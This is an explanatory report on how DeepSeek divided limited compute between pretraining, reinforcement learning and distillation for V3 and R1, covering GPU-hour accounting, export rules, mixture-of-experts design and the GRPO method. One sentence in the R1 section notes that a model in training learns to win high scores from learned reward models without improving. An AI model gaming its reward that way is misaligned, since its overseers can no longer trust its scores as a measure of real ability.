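# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: how a laboratory short of compute divided it between pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation

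## Training stages, chips and how compute is counted

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence laboratory that builds large language models and publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Two releases made it famous outside China. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, came out on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research institute Epoch AI judged R1 about equal to OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

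DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with far fewer chips than its American rivals had, while US export rules barred it from buying the best ones. It also published how many hours of chip time each model took, which few laboratories do. We can use those hours to examine where a laboratory short of compute (the arithmetic that training takes) chose to use it, and how much the choice helped. Much of the dispute over DeepSeek's figures arises because people count different parts of the compute.

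### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token it produces next.

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. For V3, it took over 95 per cent of the chip time. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and in doing so picks up language, facts and considerable skill. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook on the later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares a base model with one that has had the later training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about executive orders,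 plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, answers in two sentences.

Context extension continues pretraining on longer passages so that the model can take in more text at once. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek raised V3's limit to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, using a few per cent as much compute as pretraining.

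Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, token by token. It learns to follow instructions and to use the format of a good answer. The example sets contain millions or billions of tokens, rather than the trillions used in pretraining, so this stage takes little compute.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a second model that has learned human preferences, or a simple check of whether code passes its tests or a final number is correct. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, compares answers to the same question with one another. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and gets one right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25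 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation gives the right answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL works much better on a strong base model, as Epoch AI pointed out, because a weak one seldom produces a right answer to reinforce. Spending on pretraining therefore affects how much the model gains from later spending on RL.

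Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, it is SFT on examples written by the teacher. In a narrower version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picked. Distillation has no fixed place in the order of training stages. DeepSeek used it in V3's post-training to pass on reasoning from a model in the R1 series. The compute reported for distillation looks very small, partly because it leaves out the compute used to make the teacher.

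### From FLOP to GPU-hours to dollars

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. *CWM* (2025) explains that this is because it has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer.

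The formula needs one correction for DeepSeek's models, which are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N must therefore be the number of active parameters, those that one token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 18. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the ones before it. That compute is small for short passages and grows with their length.

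The other way to count starts from the hardware. A GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. Every chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second, which real training never reaches. Chips wait for data from memory, or for results from other chips across the network, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. So:

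GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Multiplying by a rental price per GPU-hour turns the result into dollars.

A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 30 per cent utilisation, performs about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The run therefore takes about 55,600 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on 1,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $111,000.

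Suppose the same model then goes through RL, generating and learning from 100 billion tokens at roughly the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the pretraining figure. But utilisation is usually much lower in RL than in pretraining. At 5 per cent, the chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the RL takes about 33,300 GPU-hours and costs $67,000. RL then accounts for 9 per cent of the total FLOP but 37.5 per cent of the total cost, so any statement of the share of compute a laboratory gave to RL needs to specify whether it is measured in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

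Utilisation is low in RL because the model must first generate its answers one token at a time, and the chip must fetch parameters from memory again for each new token. In pretraining the whole passage already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes the generation step as limited by memory bandwidth, with arithmetic capacity left idle. This step can also take up over 70 per cent of the running time of an RL step, according to *NgramRL* (2026).

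How low utilisation falls is much less certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and SFT on the chips that Chinese laboratories use. For RL, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. In the invented example, RL would take three times as many GPU-hours as pretraining at 1 per cent utilisation, but only about a seventh as many at 20 per cent. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI thought 5 per cent was unrealistically low for DeepSeek. V3's attention design does an unusual amount of arithmetic while generating long answers, which keeps the chip busier. It also raises the FLOP count. Epoch AI estimated that generating answers of around 4,000 tokens takes 4 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 2. At least for RL, the GPU-hours a laboratory reports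 are therefore better evidence than any figure outsiders convert from FLOP.

Converting GPU-hours to dollars adds one more assumption, the price. V3's report uses $2 per GPU-hour, while Denain and Wu allow $1.50 to $3. The resulting training cost is the GPU-hour count multiplied by an assumed price, so it doesn't show what anybody paid.

### Four quantities that all go by the name of compute

A laboratory's chip stock is all the AI chips it can use on a given date. Its total compute for a year is all the computation it runs on its chips that year, for experiments, failed runs, generating synthetic data, serving customers and training the models it releases. The final run is only the training that produced one released model. A stage, such as reinforcement learning (RL), is one part of the final run.

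The gaps between these are large. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which could supply about 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year of continuous use. V3's final run took 2.8 million, so the cluster had room for six such runs a year. The technical report prices that run at $5.6 million, while *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history well above $500 million. Both figures appear in the argument over V3, and they are compatible because the first covers a few weeks' use of some chips and the second covers the purchase of all of them.

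Experiments account for much of the difference. Lambert estimates that working out a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final runs of released models with each company's research and development compute spending (a year's total, excluding the cost of serving customers). Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai.

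This matters for the raw compute ratio, which is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, without adjusting for how well each uses it. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research and development compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. This difference might be expected, since a follower can skip experiments the leader has already run. But the evidence is thin. For OpenAI and Z.ai, the ratio falls only from 23 to 18, the periods don't quite match, the error bars are wide, and Denain and Wu call the pattern inconclusive.

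Ratios for single stages can diverge further. If a leader and a follower each use 60 units of compute on pretraining, and the leader then uses 60 on RL while the follower uses 6, the compute gap could correctly be reported as a ratio of 1 (pretraining), 10 (RL) or 1.8 (the final run as a whole).

### The chips and the export rules

Nearly all the training runs described in DeepSeek's published accounts up to R1 used chips from the American company Nvidia. The peak speeds below for the four relevant chips are for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. The newer chips have higher peak speeds with less precise 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's arithmetic. The interconnect is the link over which neighbouring chips exchange results.

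| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Interconnect (GB per second) | Position under the US rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | Restricted by the October 2022 rule |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | Restricted by the October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted by the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits; needed a licence from 2025 |

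The first US export rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and interconnect speed. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing only the interconnect. It did this with the H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic but has less than half its interconnect speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The slower interconnect is a handicap when many chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, especially in a mixture of experts, where tokens move between chips to reach their experts.

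The US government closed this route a year later. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) announced the rule of 17 October 2023, which dropped the interconnect test and kept the speed limit. The rule also limited performance density, meaning speed relative to the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said it would cover the H800 and the older A800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a fast interconnect and about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too in 2025, then approved sales that August in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

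Analysts often add up mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by arithmetic speed. An H800 then counts as 1, an A100 as about 0.3 and an H20 as 0.15. This measure doesn't account for the H800's slow links between chips. It probably also understates the usefulness of the H20, whose memory is slightly faster than the H100's, because memory speed limits how fast a model generates answers. The H20 is poor for pretraining but much better for the generation half of RL.

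### DeepSeek's main releases

The dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), except for V2's launch, which predates the log's first entry. V2's launch month and size come from *Re DeepSeek* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Ceramic.

- May 2024: V2, a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.
- 5 September 2024: V2.5, which merged the separate V2 chat and coding models.
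- 26 December 2024: V3, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active.
- 20 January 2025: R1, a reasoning model on V3's base.
- 24 March 2025: V3-0324, an update to V3 with better reasoning scores.
- 28 May 2025: R1-0528, an update to R1.
- 21 August 2025: V3.1, a single model that can answer with or without long reasoning.
- 29 September 2025: V3.2-Exp, an experimental version.
- 1 December 2025: V3.2, with a temporary variant called V3.2-Speciale.
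- 24 April 2026: V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in preview.
- 31 July 2026: the official V4-Flash, the same size as the preview, with only the post-training redone.
- 13 August 2026: the official V4-Pro.
- 10 September 2026: V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) lists at 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active for input and 16 billion for output.

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and funded DeepSeek, had been buying Nvidia chips for its own trading research before the first export rule.

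## DeepSeek-V3: nearly all the final run went to pretraining

DeepSeek trained V3 on one cluster of 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight chips each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper, reports that its engineers designed the network for up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over two thousand. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the GPU-hours for each stage, and the last column of the table below converts them to time on the whole cluster.

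| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Share | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 4.3% | 58 hours |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | 57 days |

The post-training figure of 5,000 GPU-hours is low but believable for two passes of SFT over 1.5 million examples, followed by RL. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, the SFT would need only about 540 GPU-hours at the pretraining rate. The figure apparently excludes training the models that wrote many of those examples, including an internal version of R1.

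### Checking the hours

DeepSeek reported that pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so the figure in the table was probably calculated from the rate rather than measured directly.

We can recalculate the rate from other numbers. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.926 seconds for one training step on the 2,048 chips. For most of the run, each step processed 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. At that speed, the chips process 272.8 billion tokens a day and take 3.67 days, or 180,200 GPU-hours, to process a trillion. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so this calculation checks their consistency but can't replace an outside audit.

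A rate measured on a smoothly running cluster also excludes time lost to breakdowns. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved state because training had gone wrong, but chip and cable failures can also interrupt a run. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), yet still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, so V3's much smaller cluster should have lost less time. Even if V3 had lost a tenth of its time, pretraining would have taken only about 2.96 million GPU-hours.

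The compute follows from the formula in the previous section:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the pretraining compute by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. That is about 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion that NVIDIA lists for the H100. Neither peak is quite the right comparison, because V3 used 8-bit numbers for most of its arithmetic and 16-bit for attention.

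Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token when attention is included, compared with the formula's 222 billion. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the calculated speed to 386 trillion FLOP per second. They measured 385 trillion, or 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

Context extension took over five times as long per token as pretraining. DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and 1,000 more on passages of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in all. This was under 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, but it took 4.5 per cent as many hours. Longer passages account for most of the slowdown. If the extra 28 billion FLOP per token is nearly all attention, it grows eightfold at 32,000 tokens and 32-fold at 128,000, and the average computation per token comes to about three times the pretraining figure. The rest of the slowdown came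 from the chips running less efficiently, perhaps because attention didn't use the faster 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek saved a good deal of computation by keeping passages short until the end. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens of long passages, six times as many as DeepSeek.

### Fewer operations per token

Each of V3's 61 layers applies attention, then a feed-forward step that processes every token separately. A dense model sends all tokens through the same large feed-forward block. In 58 of its layers, V3 replaces that block with 257 small ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. For each token, a router scores the other 256 and picks the eight with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

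Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts hold roughly 656 billion of V3's 671 billion. Each token uses nine experts in each layer, or about 23 billion parameters over the whole model. Attention and the other parts bring the active total to 37 billion. This design reduces FLOP directly, since only active parameters enter the formula.

How much computation V3's mixture-of-experts design saved is uncertain. V3 uses one eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the saving was presumably less than eighteenfold, because a dense model of that size would be better than V3. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, and DeepSeek's technical report contains no controlled test of that kind. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), the laboratory's earlier paper on the design, includes one at small scale. A model with 16 billion parameters, under 3 billion of them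 used for each token, matched DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40 per cent of the computation. That is a 2.5-fold saving, although the model had almost six times as many parameters as it used for each token.

Sparse models have a characteristic failure. Without correction, the router may send most tokens to a few experts. The neglected ones then learn little and the popular ones become bottlenecks, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes. The usual remedy, called an auxiliary loss, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

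total loss = prediction loss + λ × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of selections that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability the router assigns to that expert, and λ the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty evens out the load but can make the model worse at its main task, because it pushes tokens towards experts that suit them less well.

V3 balances the load across its experts mainly with a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which had worked on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each expert has a bias that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. Suppose the router has one expert left to choose for a token, and experts A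 and B score 0.700 and 0.690. If A is overloaded and B underloaded for six steps, their adjusted scores become 0.694 and 0.696, and the token goes to B. The layer still weights B's output by the original score, so the bias affects only the choice of expert.

Balancing raises FLOP per hour by keeping every chip supplied with work, though it doesn't reduce the FLOP count. The bias method does this with less harm to quality than the penalty. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. Replacing the penalty with biases raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

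The "auxiliary-loss-free" method seems to help because it lets a single passage use the experts unevenly, so that some can specialise in code, for example, rather than because it avoids a penalty, as its name implies. DeepSeek also tried a penalty that balanced the load over a whole batch of passages instead of within each one. On a 1-billion-parameter model, this penalty and the biases both reached a prediction loss of 2.253, against 2.258 for the penalty on each passage. V3 itself keeps a very weak penalty on each passage to prevent extreme imbalance.

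DeepSeek also tried to get more learning from each token. During pretraining, V3 predicts the next token and the one after it, using an extra layer that adds slightly to the FLOP and that DeepSeek can discard afterwards. In a test on a model of the same size, HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and MATH, a mathematics test, from 38.6 to 39.8, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Differences of a point or so could easily be noise.

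### Memory, precision and communication

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly helps V3 when it generates text, though it is often listed among the reasons the model was cheap to train. A model stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. If each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers each, a token would take up 32,768 numbers per layer. MLA instead stores a summary of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that encode position. At two bytes per number, over 61 layers, that comes to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

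Pretraining processes whole passages at once and keeps no such store. MLA still saves some memory there, because DeepSeek recomputes the expanded keys and values instead of storing them, but it probably accounts for little of the saving in GPU-hours. MLA matters more for RL, where the model writes long answers. DeepSeek relied on its earlier tests of MLA in V2 and ran no new comparison for V3.

The 8-bit arithmetic raises FLOP per hour, in theory by up to a factor of two. It also halves the memory for numbers stored this way and the traffic to the experts. Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier open large model trained with it. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so the software scales each group of numbers to make the largest fit the available range. One very large number can therefore push the rest of its group towards zero. DeepSeek limited this effect by using small groups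 of 128 numbers for the intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps attention, routing and the input and output layers at higher precision.

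DeepSeek tested the whole scheme by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion. In both cases the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss in 16-bit training. But training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down when DeepSeek used the coarser 128-by-128 blocks for one set of intermediate results in the backward pass. The technical report has no measurement of how much time 8-bit training saved.

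The last obstacle was communication. In each layer that had experts, DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. This took about as long as the computation, so the chips would have been idle roughly half the time if they had waited for it.

DualPipe is the schedule that fills the waiting time. It divides the layers into 16 stages on different chips and feeds batches of text in from both ends. Each chip then has a forward pass and a backward pass to work on together, and it computes one while the tokens of the other are in transit. The schedule also shortens the bubbles, the periods when a stage has nothing to do because its neighbours haven't finished:

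- standard schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)
- DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

P is the number of stages, F the time for a forward pass through one stage, B the time for a backward pass, W the part of B spent on the parameters, and FB the time for an overlapping forward and backward pass. With 16 stages and invented times of F = 2, B = 3, W = 1 and FB = 3, DualPipe reduces the idle time from 75 units to 21. In V3's measured step of 19.9 seconds, bubbles took up 2.1 seconds, or about 10 per cent. DualPipe uses more memory because it keeps two copies of the parameters.

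DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network. Links inside a server carry about 160 GB per second in practice, while those between servers carry at most 50. V3's router therefore sends each token to at most four servers. The token crosses to each server once, and the faster internal links then carry it to the chips that hold its experts. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, which would double the maximum number of crossings from four to eight. DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications among chips, a common technique that Meta used for Llama and that depends heavily on the interconnect the export rules had slowed.

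All this raises FLOP per hour without changing the FLOP count, but it required DeepSeek to set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for moving data. A cluster of H100s would probably have needed to set aside some units too, because traffic between servers runs over a separate network that the H800's restriction didn't affect.

### Where the elevenfold saving over Llama came from

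Llama 3.1 405B is the natural comparison for V3 because Meta released it five months earlier, published its weights and described its training in detail. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports training on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the formula. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model.

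| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| FLOP, by the formula | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |

Meta's hours may include later stages. Against V3's full 2.788 million, the ratio is 11.1.

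On these figures, the whole saving comes from doing fewer operations, almost entirely because V3 has fewer active parameters. V3's chips performed no more FLOP per hour than Meta's. With attention included, at the 250 and 2,448 billion FLOP per token that Zhao and colleagues give for V3 and Llama, V3's chips averaged 386 trillion FLOP per second and Llama's 344 trillion, a lead of 12 per cent. Even this lead may come from how the hours were counted, because Meta's seem to include interruptions and DeepSeek's don't. While training was running, Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion.

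The engineering probably still mattered. V3's 8-bit arithmetic gave it up to twice the peak speed of Meta's 16-bit training, but the two ran at about the same actual speed. The 8-bit arithmetic, DualPipe and the routing limit probably made up for the traffic that the experts create and for the H800's slower links. If V3's chips had sat idle half the time, the saving in GPU-hours would have fallen to about sixfold.

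The table also doesn't show that sparse activation alone lets a model reach the same quality with an eleventh of the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks, scoring 87.1 against 84.4 on MMLU and 61.6 against 49.0 on MATH. But Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also beat Llama on these two tests, with 85.0 and 54.4, and was roughly level with it over the whole set. Qwen had 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a fifth of Llama's compute. Some of Llama's disadvantage on these tests must therefore come from its data or training methods. V3 scored higher than Qwen on both tests with less than half the compute, and that difference in compute is much closer to the factor of 2.5 in the small controlled test.

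Plain text prediction gives the opposite result. On the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, Llama needed 0.542 bits per byte, V3 0.548 and Qwen 0.638, where lower is better. V3 nearly matched Llama with less than a tenth of the compute, while Qwen was far behind. How much of the saving comes from sparsity therefore depends on which skill we measure. V3's different mix of training text also complicates every comparison, because DeepSeek had increased the proportion of mathematics and code.

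Meta chose a dense model because it wanted stable training. Its experiments suggested that about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens would make the best use of the budget for a dense model. The gap would have been smaller against a rival that had already adopted mixtures of experts.

### Whether V3 escaped the scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's size, data and compute to one another and to its performance. V3's low cost led some people to think that DeepSeek had found a way around them. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, tested the part of this claim that concerns cost. His formula for the training FLOP per token is:

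(6nd + 36d²) × L

Here n is the passage length, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and L is the number of layers. The term with n covers attention and the other covers the parameters. For V3, d is 7,168 and L is 61. Press set n to 32,000 and estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. He concluded that V3 "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws".

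The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices largely cancel. He counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two, which halved his total. He also assumed passages of 32,000 tokens for most of the training, but V3 pretrained on passages of about 4,000, so his attention term is eight times too large. With both corrected, his formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches DeepSeek's own figure for compute per token. At the 300 trillion FLOP per second he assumed for each chip, that would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours. V3 needed a fifth fewer because its chips ran faster, at a speed Meta had also reached.

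These corrections don't change the conclusion. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens should take between 2.5 and 3.5 million GPU-hours on these chips, and DeepSeek reported a number in that range. Anyone can check the number of active parameters because the weights are public, but the token count comes only from DeepSeek. A sceptic who thinks the reported hours are too low would therefore have to argue that V3 was trained on more tokens than DeepSeek reported.

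Press said explicitly that his formulas don't relate directly to performance. We can use them to tell that V3's compute was ordinary for a model of its active size, but not why that much was enough for V3 to rival Llama 3.1 405B.

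## DeepSeek-R1: a small reinforcement learning budget on a finished base model

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, so the two models have the same architecture and size. It published no costs for this training when it released R1, but reported the GPU-hours in September 2025, in a supplement to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through RL alone, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating its SFT examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The table below adds these figures to V3's.

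| Run or stage | H800 GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | 90.8% |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | 4.1% |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.4% |
| Creating SFT data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.4% |
| Total | 2,935,000 | 100% |

The three R1 rows come to 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of the total. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips could have supplied that in three days. The total includes the 5,000 GPU-hours of V3's own post-training, which isn't strictly a step towards R1, because R1 starts from the base model. But DeepSeek used the finished V3 to tidy up R1's examples and grade some of its answers, and leaving those hours out would hardly change the shares.

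Some press reports garbled these figures. The paper gives the number of chips as "64*8", which BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* turned into 648. At 198 hours, 648 chips would give 128,000 GPU-hours instead of 101,000. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* has the right number of chips but pairs the price for all three rows with only the 80 hours of the second run.

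### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns each answer's score into an advantage, the adjusted score from the earlier example with four answers. For an answer i with score rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × Dᵢ

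Here ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek generates 8,192 answers at a time, splits them into 16 batches and updates the model after each, so the model has changed 15 times by the last batch. The clip function limits ρᵢ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that moving an answer's probability further does not increase the objective.

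The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of it. If x is the reference model's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, then Dᵢ = x − log x − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

DeepSeek's score for reasoning problems adds a reward for a correct answer to an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Suppose each is worth one point and the model writes four answers:

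| Answer | Correct | Format | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Before any update, every ρ is 1 and the advantages average zero. If training makes A 1.1 times as likely and D 0.9 times as likely, their terms become 1.56 and −1.27, and the average over the four answers rises to 0.07. Training therefore pushes the model towards A and away from D, and does not push B or C either way.

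DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. In the first RL stage of R1, it set ε to 10, so the limit applies only once an answer has become 11 times as likely. It set β to 0.001, so even an answer ten times as likely as under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 0.0014. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

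### What GRPO and rule-based scoring save

The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes advantages with a second network, the value model, which predicts the final score at each token. An answer earns a positive advantage if it scores higher than predicted. GRPO uses the group's mean score as the baseline instead.

A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. For V3, it would add 671 billion parameters, which take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, plus the other values that training stores for each parameter. It would also add computation. GRPO takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, by the method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026): 2 to generate the answer, 2 to run the reference model over it and 6 to train on it. Training a value model of the same size on the same tokens would add at least 6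 more, or 60 per cent.

In DeepSeek's comparison, this saving did not reduce quality. On a 16-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, PPO with its usual default settings did considerably worse than GRPO. PPO nearly caught up when DeepSeek made it rely less on the value model's predictions by changing a setting called λ. This fits the paper's explanation that the final score is hard to predict from a partial answer when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO does need several answers to every question to form a baseline, and DeepSeek used 16.

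Rule-based scoring also saves compute, because checking a number or testing code needs no model in the chips' memory. Running tests can be slow, so DeepSeek's software does it while the chips generate other answers. A learned reward model has to process every answer, and the one DeepSeek later used for helpfulness had the same architecture as R1, so running it would add about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning mainly because a model in training finds ways to get high scores from them without improving, and retraining them to prevent this takes more compute.

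### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, without example answers to imitate. A short prompt template called for reasoning followed by an answer. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

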